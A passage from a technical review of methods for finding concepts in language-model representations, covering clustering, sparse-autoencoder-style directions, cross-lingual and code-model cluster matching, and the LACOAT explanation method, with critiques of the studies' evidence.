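If all eight combinations of the properties are equally common, the best two clusters are food and everything else. The best four clusters also separate French words from the rest. Plurals separate from singulars only with eight clusters, and they are then spread over four of them. These methods would not produce a single cluster for "plural" at any K, although plurality is as real a property in this example as the others.

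Ward's tree doesn't solve the problem, because its groups are nested. It can divide food words into French food and other food, but it can't also put "crêpes" in a group of plurals that includes non-food words. The number of clusters needed also grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten independent yes/no properties have 1,024 combinations, more than the 1,000 clusters that most of the early work used.

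### Concepts as overlapping directions

An alternative is to treat each concept as a component of the vector, so that one vector can contain many concepts. Sparse autoencoders work this way. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive this picture mathematically. They assume that hidden variables z₁ to z_ℓ, such as tense, topic or sentiment, generate both the text so far, x, and the next token. For a model trained to predict the next token, they show that under certain conditions

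f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

where f(x) is the model's vector for the text, log p(zᵢ | x) is the list of log-probabilities of the possible values of concept i given the text, and A and b are a fixed matrix and a fixed vector. Each value of each concept has its own column in A. The vector is therefore a sum of these columns, each multiplied by a log-probability, plus b. Two texts can share the component for "plural" and differ in every other.

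The result requires three conditions:

- The model's output vectors for the possible next tokens must vary in enough directions to span the whole space.
- The text so far must almost completely determine the concepts.
- Any two possible next tokens must imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts.

The first condition is mild, but the second fails, at least in part, for ambiguous text. The third seems hardest to satisfy, since "croissants" and "parliament" suggest very different topics. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that each token relates to only a few of the many concepts. The theorem also assumes that concepts of this kind generate text, so it can't be evidence that they do. The theorem applies to the vector from which a model predicts the next token, not to the lower layers or to a model like BERT that fills in blanks.

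Their method trains a small network to split f(x) into components and rebuild it from them, with a penalty that encourages it to use few concepts at a time. They apply this penalty to something close to the probabilities rather than to the log-probabilities, because a log-probability of 0 means the concept is certainly present, whereas most sparse autoencoders treat 0 as "absent".

To test the components, they used pairs of texts that differ in a single concept and trained a linear classifier on each of 27 such contrasts. They measured how closely the components agreed with the classifiers on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of their method and 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, their method was often ahead, but not by a statistically significant margin. On eight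 datasets where the test data differed from the training data, it was ahead in nearly all settings.

This is moderate evidence that the method beats sparse autoencoders. It provides little evidence on whether directions describe concepts better than clusters do, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the two. The classifiers used as the standard are also linear, so the test can't detect a concept that has no single direction.

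### Concepts as curved surfaces

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. The months, for example, form a cycle, with December just before January. If a model arranges them in a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle, and no straight line through the space puts them in order. Specht and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some structures in language models have several dimensions and are not linear. They treat each concept as a manifold, here a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

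After a method called UMAP compresses the vectors, an algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense regions. These can be shaped like a ring or a long curved band, because HDBSCAN doesn't use cluster centres and only needs each part of a region to be dense. It also gives each vector in a dense region a degree of membership in every cluster.

Across the models studied, the median share of tokens assigned to a cluster was about 45 per cent. K-means and Ward's method would have put the other 55 per cent into clusters too. Some of these tokens may still belong to rare concepts, since a dense region needs at least 50 of the 100,000 tokens. The median score for how well dense regions are separated, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.27, compared with about 0.5 in image models. The clusters in language models therefore seem to blend into each other more.

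Specht and colleagues also tested their score for comparing the groupings of two layers against three other measures. All four almost always rated a direct neighbour as the most similar layer, but their score separated neighbours from other layers more sharply. The best neighbour was 2.5 standard deviations above the average layer on their score, compared with 1.3 on the most common linear measure and 1.7 on its non-linear version.

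These results show that the groupings are useful for comparing layers, but not that the concepts are curved. Specht and colleagues didn't run the same comparison with k-means clusters, so clusters of any shape could produce the sharper score. UMAP also distorts distances, so a band that is curved in its output may not be curved in the model.

Their memberships don't solve the problem of overlapping properties either. A token's membership describes how strongly it belongs to each dense region, and any shortfall from a total of 1 represents noise or uncertainty. A token that belongs half to "plural nouns" and half to "French food" is therefore not represented as fully plural and fully about French food. Directions allow properties to overlap, and manifolds allow them to have unusual shapes, so each could be right for different concepts.

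### The case for clustering

Dalvi and colleagues partly address the overlap problem by letting annotators give a cluster several labels. An analyst can then recover a property that spans several clusters by collecting every cluster with the same label, such as "Germany" or "first name". In the example with "crêpes", "plural" is the union of four clusters. This works only if K is large enough to separate the properties and whoever labels the clusters notices every property. ChatGPT often missed some when asked for one short label.

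Clustering also assumes less about how a model encodes concepts. It needs no theory of how text arises and doesn't involve training a second network. Liu and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for their network, along with a range of penalties, whereas clustering mainly requires choosing the sample, distance measure, algorithm and K. Each cluster consists of words in actual sentences, which people can read and dispute.

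These are good reasons to use clusters for exploring a model, but weaker reasons to treat them as the units in which the model represents language. An experiment could help to decide whether the model represents a property like plurality with clusters or a direction. One could find the average difference between the vectors of singular and plural nouns within clusters about food, then check whether adding it to the vectors of singular nouns about sport moves them close to the matching plurals. If it does, plurality is a shared direction, and the four clusters of plurals are by-products of the method. If the difference varies between clusters, the clusters would be closer to the model's own organisation.

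## Comparing models: fine-tuning, languages and program code

Analysts can match one model's clusters with another's instead of with a list of linguistic categories. This needs no labels, so it can include clusters that nobody can name. Durrani and colleagues used this method in 2022 to find out what fine-tuning changes. Later studies compared clusters from different languages, and clusters of program code before and after small edits to the code.

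### How to match two sets of clusters

Durrani and colleagues ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same sentences, then sorted each layer's vectors into 600 clusters with Ward's method. Every clustered occurrence of a word therefore belongs to one cluster in each model. A cluster C₁ from one model matches a cluster C₂ from the other if

|C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁| ≥ θ, with θ = 0.95

where |C₁ ∩ C₂| is the number of occurrences that the two clusters share. Only clusters with more than five different words count. The overlap between two layers is the percentage of clusters in one that match some cluster in the other.

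The result depends on which model supplies C₁. Suppose the original model has a cluster of 100 occurrences of film words such as "plot" and "scene", and fine-tuning for sentiment splits it into 60 occurrences from favourable reviews and 40 from unfavourable ones.

| C₁ | C₂ | Shared | Shared / size of C₁ | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable part (60), fine-tuned model | Whole cluster (100), original model | 60 | 1.00 | Yes |
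| Whole cluster (100), original model | Favourable part (60), fine-tuned model | 60 | 0.60 | No |

If C₁ always comes from the fine-tuned model, a split like this leaves the overlap at 100 per cent, even though the split may be the most important effect of fine-tuning. If C₁ always comes from the original model, mergers also leave the overlap at 100 per cent. Durrani and colleagues don't specify which model C₁ comes from.

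*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* avoids the problem by using Jaccard similarity, |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|, which divides the number of shared members by the number of distinct members in the two clusters together. Here it is 60/100 = 0.6 in both directions. The study also pairs clusters one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Splitting a cluster then lowers the score, because only one of the two parts can be paired with the original.

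### How much fine-tuning changes the clusters

Durrani and colleagues studied cased BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT. They fine-tuned each model on three tasks:

- SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- Hate speech detection, which asks whether a text is toxic.

The clusters came from each task's training text. The table compares the clusters of the sentiment models with those of the original models.

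| Model | Overlap in the embedding layer | Overlap higher up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 52% | High in the lower layers, then falls to almost nothing |
| XLM-R | 46% | Similar, but some clusters also match clusters from higher layers of the original |
| ALBERT | 38% | Only in the first two or three layers |

They conclude that lower layers keep general knowledge of language while higher layers adapt to the task. ALBERT fits this explanation because its layers share weights, so it can't adapt the higher layers without changing the lower ones.

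An appendix to the paper compares the layers of each original model with one another. As many as 40 per cent of clusters match across the lower layers, up to about layer 5, but fewer than 10 per cent match across the higher layers. Some of the matching between different layers of XLM-R would therefore exist without fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence for Durrani and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning moved concepts downwards.

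The low figure for higher layers also shows how strict the test is. Moving from one upper layer to another within the same model loses over 90 per cent of the matches, although *Beyond Linear Concepts* later found that groupings change gradually from layer to layer. An overlap near zero between an original and a fine-tuned model therefore proves that the clusters changed, but the change could be modest. About half of the embedding layer's clusters also fail to match, and it seems unlikely that learning to judge film reviews reorganised half of BERT's vocabulary. A small shift in the vectors can probably change many borders between neighbouring clusters. Durrani and colleagues don't report a control in which the same model is fine-tuned twice with different random seeds. Matching the two results would show how much overlap to expect from models that learned the same task.

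### Fewer grammatical clusters

The comparison with linguistic categories doesn't have this weakness, because a cluster of nouns can change its members and still be a cluster of nouns. The table shows the share of clusters across all layers that matched a category, before and after fine-tuning for sentiment.

| Model | Semantic tags | Chunking | CCG supertags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 23.5% → 17.0% | 27.3% → 21.4% | 20.6% → 15.1% |
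| XLM-R | 22.6% → 18.0% | 22.1% → 19.9% | 17.9% → 15.2% |
| ALBERT | 27.3% → 5.3% | 32.6% → 8.2% | 25.6% → 4.1% |

The share of clusters that matched a part of speech fell from 17.6 to 11.2 per cent in BERT and from 20.6 to 15.1 per cent in XLM-R, mostly in the upper layers. In the final layers of the BERT sentiment model, it was under 5 per cent. The pattern was the same for the other two tasks.

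Durrani and colleagues infer that parts of speech matter for predicting missing words but aren't critical for judging sentiment. That may be true, but the fall in matches doesn't show that the upper layers lost the information, because clusters follow the largest differences between vectors. If fine-tuning adds a large difference between positive and negative sentences, nouns and verbs can stop forming separate clusters even though a probe could still tell them apart. In a 2020 study that Durrani and colleagues cite, Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers without "catastrophic forgetting" of linguistic knowledge. Both results can hold if the upper layers still encode grammar but it no longer accounts for the largest differences between vectors.

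### Clusters that belong to one output class

Durrani and colleagues compared clusters with the task's labels to see what replaced the grammatical clusters. They call a cluster positive if at least 95 per cent of its occurrences come from sentences labelled positive, negative if at least 95 per cent come from sentences labelled negative, and neutral otherwise.

In the original models, every cluster at every layer was neutral. In the fine-tuned sentiment models, the final layers contained many positive and negative clusters, and ALBERT had them from layer 3 onwards. Chance can't explain this, because if half of the sentences are positive, the probability that a random cluster of 20 occurrences contains at least 19 from positive sentences is about 1 in 50,000. The hate speech models similarly developed toxic and non-toxic clusters.

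Durrani and colleagues take these clusters as a sign that the models rely on individual words for their predictions. Such clusters could also help someone mislead the classifier. However, a word's vector in the upper layers reflects its whole sentence, so an occurrence of "film" might join a positive cluster because "wonderful" appears two words earlier. One could check this by counting the words that occur in both positive and negative clusters. If "film" appears in both, the clusters reflect the sentence's sentiment, and the word itself contributes little.

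There are probably fewer such clusters on new text, because the models saw the labels of these sentences during fine-tuning and could have memorised some of them.

No cluster on MNLI belonged to a single class. This is expected because the task depends on how two sentences relate, and few words appear only in sentences that follow from another sentence. Durrani and colleagues also suspect that the relevant units are phrases, which their word-level method can't represent.

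Negative clusters dominated the last two layers of BERT, while ALBERT had more positive ones. To test whether this reflects a bias in the predictions, the researchers ran the three sentiment models on 37,000 random sentences. BERT labelled 69.5 per cent of them negative, XLM-R 67.4 per cent and ALBERT 64.4 per cent. They found no clear evidence of a link between the balance of clusters and prediction bias. ALBERT labelled most sentences negative despite its many positive clusters, and the order of only three models could easily be a coincidence.

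### Two measures for several languages

In *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces*, Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) applied cluster matching to multilingual models. Because German and English text share few word occurrences, the researchers needed other ways to decide whether two clusters correspond, and defined two measures.

CALIGN (concept alignment) uses a translation dictionary. The analyst clusters each language separately. A cluster C_s in one language is aligned with a cluster C_t in another if

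(number of words in C_s with a translation in C_t) / |C_s| ≥ 0.8

CALIGN is the percentage of a language's clusters that are aligned with some cluster in the other language. For example, if an English cluster contains translations of eight of the ten colour words in a German cluster, the fraction is 0.8, so the German cluster is aligned. Mousi and colleagues compare only clusters that have more than five different words and differ in size by at most 40 per cent. The size limit prevents one huge English cluster from matching many small German ones.

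To compute COLAP (concept overlap), the analyst clusters text from several languages together, without using a dictionary. COLAP is the percentage of clusters in which at least two languages each supply at least 30 per cent of the words. A cluster that is 75 per cent English therefore doesn't count. The threshold suits pairs of languages, but in a pool of five equally common languages, a perfectly mixed cluster would fail because each language would supply only 20 per cent of its words.

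Overlap and alignment don't always occur together. One cluster in a lower layer overlaps because it mixes German and English words that contain "olog", but these words need not be translations of each other. Conversely, the German and English colour words might lie far apart in the model and still be aligned.

*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) makes a similar distinction for single concepts in text embeddings. In the weak view, "Hund" must be closer to "dog" than other German words such as "Katze" are. In the strong view, it must also be closer to "dog" than English words such as "cat" are. CALIGN resembles the weak view and COLAP the strong one, but both metrics apply to whole groups of words.

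### What multilingual models share

Mousi and colleagues studied mBERT, XLM-R and mT5, a multilingual Google model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They fine-tuned mT5 to translate, mBERT to recognise named entities and XLM-R to judge sentiment. The text was in English, German, French, Spanish and Arabic. They clustered with k-means (K = 600) and used parallel text, in which each sentence has a translation. They built the dictionary from the same text with machine translation software, allowing up to ten translations per word.

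CALIGN increased with depth. In the lower layers, clusters often consisted of words with a common ending, such as "-ly" in English or "-lich" in German, and few of these had a counterpart in the other language. In layer 12, both languages had a cluster of colour words. In the original mT5, up to 20 per cent of clusters were aligned in the encoder but under 3 per cent in the decoder. Mousi and colleagues speculate that the decoder needs to keep languages separate to generate fluent text in one of them.

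Fine-tuning raised alignment, mainly in the higher layers. Alignment peaked at 42 per cent for German and English in the mBERT model that recognises named entities. In all three models it dipped again in the last layer, which the researchers attribute to that layer adapting to the output.

COLAP usually peaked at around 50 per cent, but it varied widely between language pairs. In mT5's decoder before fine-tuning, it reached about 80 per cent for French and English but only 25 per cent for Arabic and English. Mousi and colleagues attribute this variation to how closely the languages are related. German is more closely related to English than French is, yet it overlapped less with English, which they suggest is due to differences in word order. Shared spelling seems at least as likely an explanation, since English has borrowed much of its vocabulary from French, and words with the same spelling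 start from the same vectors. Arabic has its own script, so it shares no spellings with English. Repeating the measurement without words that the two languages spell alike would separate the two explanations.

Fine-tuning for translation increased the overlap between German and English in mT5, except at the end of the decoder, where it fell to fewer than 5 per cent of clusters. mBERT showed no such drop. A model can recognise place names by grouping places from all languages together, but a translation model has to write in a particular language.

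### Does alignment explain transfer to new languages?

Some fine-tuned models can do their task in languages that the fine-tuning didn't include, which researchers call zero-shot performance. Mousi and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on French–English translation and found that alignment with English also rose for German and Spanish. The model could also translate both languages. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure agreement with human translations from 0 to 100, averaged over four test sets.

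| Translation into English from | mT5 fine-tuned on this pair | mT5 fine-tuned only on French–English | Original mT5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 37.2 | 23.0 | 0.1 |
| Spanish | 42.1 | 27.7 | 0.1 |

mBERT gave a similar result. After fine-tuning on English and German, its F1 score for named entity recognition rose from under 6 to 77.9 in French and 68.0 in Spanish.

Mousi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation and that their method can't show whether a model uses the shared concepts. The comparison with the original models is also uninformative, because those models had never learned to translate or tag names in any language. Fine-tuning taught the task and raised alignment at the same time, so the table can't separate their effects. The evidence would be more convincing if languages with better alignment also had better zero-shot scores, across many languages.

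*Can you map it to English?* (2025) measured alignment for individual test questions. Its basic measure, DALI, checks whether a model's vectors for matching texts in two languages are more similar than its vectors for mismatched ones. A stricter version also requires the matching pair to be more similar than mismatched texts within one language. The paper concludes that alignment is necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it. This seems to summarize Mousi and colleagues' results better than their claim that alignment facilitates zero-shot ability.

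### Separately trained models

CALIGN also leaves unclear whether two languages have matching clusters because one model learned both or because people talk about the same things in both. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with models that each learned only one language. Most of their experiments use the Goldfish family, whose models have the same architecture but different vocabularies and training texts. The main models have 125 million parameters. An audit found at most 0.1 per cent English in the non-English training texts.

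They gave translated sentences to two models and compared the vectors with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), without any clustering. CKA measures whether sentences that are similar to each other in one model are also similar in the other. Identical patterns of similarity score 1, even if one set of vectors is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. As a control, they shuffled the sentences of one language so that each was paired with a sentence that wasn't its translation.

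| Last layer, average of 36 language pairs | Translations | Shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole sentences | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Single words | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The gap appeared for every pair and every layer, and it widened with more training text. Related languages were more alike, with a score of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Differences in syntax predicted the score better than any other factor tested (a rank correlation of −0.64). This agrees with *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024), which studied ten models and six languages. It found that a linear map can align concepts across languages in large enough models, and that the map works best for languages of a similar type and for abstract concepts.

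CKA can overstate similarity because a few strongly varying components may dominate it, so Zhou and colleagues added two tests. They first showed that a single rotation, fitted on translated sentences, maps one model's vectors onto the other's. They then took a vector from the English model while it completed a factual sentence, such as one about a capital city, rotated it and inserted it into the German model. In most cases the German model switched to the English model's answer. This is stronger evidence than any of the cluster comparisons because the inserted vector changed the German model's output.

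Some of the alignment Mousi and colleagues found would therefore probably exist without joint training. The need for a rotation also shows how CALIGN can be high when COLAP is low. Two languages can have the same arrangement of concepts in different parts of the space, so that nearly every cluster has a counterpart but none overlaps. Joint training may mostly help by putting the two arrangements in the same place. Nobody seems to have run CALIGN on two monolingual models, although the dictionary would work the same way.

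CALIGN rises with depth, while the similarity between Zhou and colleagues' models hardly changes from layer to layer. This is probably because the measures react differently to spelling. Clusters in the lower layers often group words that share letters, a similarity that translation doesn't preserve, whereas averaging over a whole sentence hides such details.

### Clusters of program code

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* applied the method to programs from CodeNet, a public collection. It studied CodeBERT, the related model UniXCoder, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a text-generating model. The study used k-means instead of Ward's method and chose K = 350 by trial because the elbow method, as with ordinary text, showed no clear bend.

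The study excluded tokens that occur more than 15,000 times, such as "int", "{" and ";", because they would fill large, uninformative clusters. Much of a program's structure depends on these tokens, and without them the results mostly concern names, operators and less common keywords.

The parser Tree-sitter assigned the syntactic tags using each programming language's rules, which avoids the circularity of the BERT-based taggers in the 2022 studies.

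No standard list of meanings exists for code, so people and a language model supplied the semantic labels. Computer science students with Java experience labelled 500 clusters by hand, using the tokens and examples of the code around them. A language model then did the same, and the study mentions both GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash in this role. The final prompt contained worked examples and the lines of code, along with a request for a label, several semantic tags and a description. The researchers reduced 1,724 different labels to a list of 43 tags, and 21 clusters received the tag "Unclear Behavioral Role".

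A single expert rated 95.8 per cent of GPT-4o's labels acceptable. The expert preferred GPT-4o's semantic tags to the human ones in 83.2 per cent of cases, but its syntactic labels in only 38.4 per cent. ChatGPT's labels for BERT's clusters also leaned towards meaning. With only one rater, we cannot tell how much the expert's ratings reflect personal taste.

### Fine-tuning code models

The study fine-tuned CodeBERT and UniXCoder on three tasks: predicting each token's syntactic tag, detecting programs that won't compile, and identifying the programming language. The table shows the share of layer 12 clusters that matched a syntactic tag (at θ = 0.90) or a shared word beginning (at θ = 0.80).

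| Model and category | Original | Syntactic tags | Compile errors | Programming language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBERT, syntactic tag | 94% | 97% | 87% | 84% |
| CodeBERT, shared beginning | 33% | 35% | 37% | 12% |
| UniXCoder, syntactic tag | 27% | 98% | 71% | 65% |
| UniXCoder, shared beginning | 11% | 32% | 34% | 23% |

As the study reports, learning to tag syntax raised the share of both syntactic and spelling-based clusters in both models. For the other two tasks, the study describes a modest decline in both kinds and a shift towards more abstract, semantic groupings, but its figures only partly support this. CodeBERT lost syntactic matches, while UniXCoder gained many. Clusters whose members begin with the same letters became clearly less common only in CodeBERT, after it learned to identify languages.

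The evidence for more semantic groupings comes mostly from interpreting the clusters that matched no syntactic tag. According to the paper's text, only 2 or 3 such clusters remained after training on programming languages, but its table lists 42 to 77 of 350, depending on the threshold, which is more than the 18 to 36 in the original CodeBERT.

The language task also used different text. Its clusters come from programs in six languages, with about 165 possible tags, judging by the published percentages, compared with 72 for the other tasks. Some of the change may therefore come from the programs. Durrani and colleagues, by contrast, clustered the same sentences before and after fine-tuning.

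### Are the code clusters stable?

The study also rewrote programs without changing what they do, clustered them again and paired the old clusters with the new ones by Jaccard similarity. Its Cluster Sensitivity Index is 1 minus the average similarity, so 0 means identical clusters.

| Change | Index |
| --- | --- |
| Renaming variables and functions | 0.32 |
| Negating true/false expressions | 0.23 |
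| Inserting statements that do nothing | 0.42 |
| Reordering statements | 0.47 |

The study reports an average index of 0.288 and calls the clusters robust. That average covers all 14 entries in its table, three of which are fine-tuned models rather than code edits. Two of those three have an index of exactly 0, which would mean that fine-tuning changed none of the clusters. This is hard to reconcile with the changes in the previous table and may be an error. The 11 code edits alone average 0.31, about the score of two equally large clusters that share 81% of their members.

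The study lacks a baseline for judging whether 0.31 is low. Because k-means depends on its random starting centres, two runs on unchanged code would also differ somewhat. If they differed by 0.25, renaming variables would hardly matter, but if they differed by only 0.02, the clusters would be rather fragile.

### What carried over from natural language

As in BERT, shared word pieces produce many spelling-based clusters in the lower layers of code models, but in code models these clusters persist to the final layer. About a third of CodeBERT's final-layer clusters share a beginning and nearly as many share an ending, whereas only 5 of BERT's 1,000 final-layer clusters matched a suffix. The code study used a looser threshold, which explains some of the difference. Another likely reason is that programmers choose names such as "sum1" and "ans1" systematically, so spelling remains informative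 about a name's role. Many of these clusters are also syntactically uniform, for example groups of variable names with the same ending.

The three code models also differ more than the study's claim of consistent patterns suggests. Before fine-tuning, 94 per cent of final-layer clusters matched a syntactic tag in CodeBERT, compared with 78 per cent in DeepSeek-Coder and 27 per cent in UniXCoder. The English-only models in ConceptX differed far less in their overall match.

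The study didn't test whether clusters in code models each come to belong to one output class, as they did for sentiment. It reports that training on language identification produced groupings that generalise across programming languages. This is unexpected, since a model that has to tell Python from JavaScript benefits from keeping them apart. An analyst could check the result with COLAP by treating each programming language as a language and comparing the overlap on the same programs before and after fine-tuning.

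## Using clusters and learned codebooks to explain predictions

A model can give words or sentences similar vectors without using what they have in common to make its predictions. For example, a film review classifier might compute a score w·x + b in its last step, where x is the vector of a review, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. Reviews with British and American spelling might form two well-separated clusters. But if w is perpendicular to the direction that separates them, moving a review along that direction from one cluster to the other doesn't change its score.

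To explain a prediction with clusters, a researcher has to find the clusters that matter for that input and then test whether the output depends on them. Yu and colleagues built Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT) to do this. Two later methods follow most of the same steps but replace the clustering with a learned codebook.

### The four parts of LACOAT

LACOAT starts with a model and the training data for one task. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R to judge film reviews, detect toxic comments, compare pairs of sentences (MNLI) and tag parts of speech. They also prompted the chat version of Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning it. They then used Ward's method to group each layer's vectors into 400 or 600 clusters. For tasks that classify whole sentences, these vectors include one for the classification token of every training sentence, so some clusters are groups of sentences.

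The next part selects the vectors that mattered for one prediction, using integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017. Let F be the model's score for the class it predicted. The method moves in a straight line from a neutral starting point x′, here a vector of zeros, to the actual input x. At each point it measures how much F would change if one number of the input changed slightly. The attribution of the number xᵢ is

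(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line)

Yu and colleagues approximate the average gradient along the path with 500 steps. Averaging matters because a model that is already certain may not react to small changes. For example, if F = min(x, 1), the gradient at x = 2 is 0, which suggests that x is irrelevant. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in F. The attributions of all the inputs always add up to the total change in F. LACOAT keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total attribution.

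A logistic regression classifier, like the one that built BERT ConceptNet, then assigns each selected vector to a cluster. On held-out vectors from BERT's last layer, it chose the right cluster 84 per cent of the time for part-of-speech tagging and 68 per cent for film reviews. Its top five choices included the right cluster 99 and 94 per cent of the time, respectively. Many neighbouring clusters are therefore so close together that a new sentence could easily get a different explanation.

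The last part, PlausiFyer, sends ChatGPT the input and the cluster's content and asks for the most prominent relation between them. The prompt leaves out the model's prediction. When Yu and colleagues included it, ChatGPT explained how the input, the cluster and the predicted label fit together, whether or not the label was correct.

NxPlain, a web tool that Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues released in 2023, displays the most salient words of a sentence beside the clusters they belong to. Users can also browse the clusters of a whole corpus.

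### One review from start to finish

In one of LACOAT's examples, BERT classified a negative film review containing the phrase "laughing stock" as positive. In the last layer, integrated gradients selects only the classification token, because BERT's classifier uses only that token's vector. The logistic regression assigns the token to a cluster of training sentences, and LACOAT displays five of its sentences at random. Some are favourable ("manages to charm") and others are not ("never quite lives up to its promise"). ChatGPT found no clear relation between them and the review.

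Yu and colleagues then used a program that searches for small edits that change a prediction. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" made BERT correctly classify the review as negative. (An appendix says the new prediction is positive, probably by mistake.) The edited review belonged to a different cluster, whose sentences ChatGPT described as negative opinions and criticisms.

The mixed cluster is a useful warning that BERT's prediction may be unreliable. But the change of cluster doesn't confirm that the cluster caused the prediction, because both are computed from the same vector. Any edit that moves the vector far enough to change the prediction will probably also move it to another cluster. The edit's effect on the prediction is better evidence of the cause, and it suggests that BERT treated "laughing" as a sign of a good comedy.

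In lower layers, the selected tokens are ordinary words. For a review that RoBERTa judged negative, the cluster at the embedding layer contained comparative and superlative adjectives, both favourable and unfavourable. The cluster at layer 6 contained mostly unfavourable adjectives and adverbs. So for sentence classification, the word clusters that most earlier research describes help explain predictions only below the last layer.

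Some explanations also suggest biases to investigate. RoBERTa classified a harmless comment with religious terms as toxic, and LACOAT assigned it to a cluster full of insults. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate religion and culture with toxicity, but they didn't test this.

### Clusters and output classes

Yu and colleagues assign a cluster to an output class if more than 90 per cent of its members come from sentences of that class. On film reviews, 78 per cent of the last-layer clusters in BERT meet this threshold, as do 95 per cent in RoBERTa and 94 per cent in XLM-R. On MNLI, where Durrani and colleagues had found no such clusters of words, the figures are 82 per cent for RoBERTa and 58 per cent for XLM-R. The classification tokens probably explain why the two studies' results differ.

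BERT had no class-based clusters on MNLI, although its accuracy was 84.0 per cent, almost the same as XLM-R's 84.5. Yu and colleagues assume that the task may have been too complex for BERT, but its accuracy shows that it had learned the task. Clustering did not show how. The vectors may differ more by some other property, such as the topic of the sentences, than by the answer.

The Llama-2 results show the opposite error. At the embedding layer, 399 of the 400 film-review clusters each contain reviews from only one class. Yu and colleagues represent each review by the last token of the prompt, which is presumably always the same. Its vector can't contain information about the review at this point, because no layer has processed the text yet. Given identical vectors, Ward's method would produce one huge cluster and 399 clusters with a single member, which can only contain one class. The published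 figures fit this explanation closely. Only 2.88 per cent of reviews were in a cluster that matched the predicted class, and 399 is also 2.88 per cent of the 13,878 training sentences. A minimum cluster size would have prevented this error.

### How people rated the explanations

The main human evaluation used 50 explanations and four annotators according to the paper's main text, but 100 explanations and three annotators according to an appendix. The table shows how many majority verdicts were favourable, split by whether the model's prediction was correct.

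| Question | Correct predictions (28) | Wrong predictions (22) | Agreement (κ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the cluster related to the input? | 28 | 20 | 0.35 |
| Does the cluster help you understand the prediction? | 27 | 17 | 0.41 |
| Does ChatGPT's text help? | 16 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Does the text describe the cluster accurately? | 17 | 5 | 0.47 |
| Is the text relevant to the task? | 17 | 6 | 0.80 |

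The clusters did much better than ChatGPT's text, which annotators found accurate in only 22 of 50 cases. For wrong predictions, ChatGPT mostly wrote that there was no relation, so the text was least useful where people most need an explanation. Annotators had no comparison cluster, and a random cluster of the predicted class might have seemed helpful too, since nearly all of a model's last-layer clusters can belong to one class.

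In another evaluation, four annotators rated three explanations of each prediction: LACOAT's, a list of salient words from integrated gradients, and one from COCKATIEL, another concept-based method. They rated LACOAT's at least as useful as the other two in 72 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the annotator. These figures include ties, so an annotator who always rated all three equally would have given each method 100 per cent, and the paper doesn't report the same figure for the other methods. LACOAT's explanations also covered layers 0, 6 and 12, while the others covered one layer each, which gave annotators more information.

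### Removing a cluster from the vector

To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues checked whether the prediction changed when they removed the concept. They averaged the training vectors in the selected cluster and subtracted this mean from the classification token's vector in RoBERTa's last layer. RoBERTa's own classifier then made a prediction from the resulting vector. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

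| Task | Accuracy before | After subtracting a random vector | After subtracting the cluster mean | Predictions that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 96.3% | 96.1% | 55.9% | 44.0% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 91.9% | 51.8% | 46.4% |
| MNLI | 87.7% | 88.1% | 82.1% | 8.8% |

The random control is easy to pass. In 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 4 per cent of its length along any given direction, so it hardly affects the few directions the classifier uses.

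Subtracting the cluster mean, on the other hand, removes far more than one concept. If a sentence's vector is c + d, where c is the cluster mean and d is how the sentence differs from it, subtracting c leaves only d. This removes everything typical of the cluster, including information about the predicted class. With nothing left to indicate the class, a two-way classifier should be right about half the time, which is close to the 55.9 and 51.8 per cent in the table.

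MNLI doesn't fit this account, because guessing among three answers would give about 33 per cent. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread across several clusters. If so, the one cluster LACOAT displays isn't the main reason for most MNLI predictions.

A more informative control would subtract the mean of a different cluster from the same class. If this hurt the prediction as much, the test would show only that the vector contains information about the class, which is already known.

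### Learned codebooks as a replacement for clustering

Ward's method limits LACOAT to about 200,000 vectors. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (February 2026) learns the groups by training a small network instead. Its input is h, the vector of a word or classification token at one layer, usually the last. An encoder first adjusts this vector slightly:

z = (1 − α)·h + α·LN(W·h + b)

W, b and α are learned, and LN rescales the result to a standard size. Because α stays below 0.5, more than half of the weight stays on the original vector. The method then compares z with each of 400 codebook vectors and replaces it with v, the one at the smallest angle. During training it picks at random among the five nearest, favouring closer ones, which keeps more of the codebook in use. A decoder reads the codebook vectors for the whole sentence and produces ẑ, its attempt to rebuild z. Training minimises

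‖z − ẑ‖² + 0.25·‖z − v‖²

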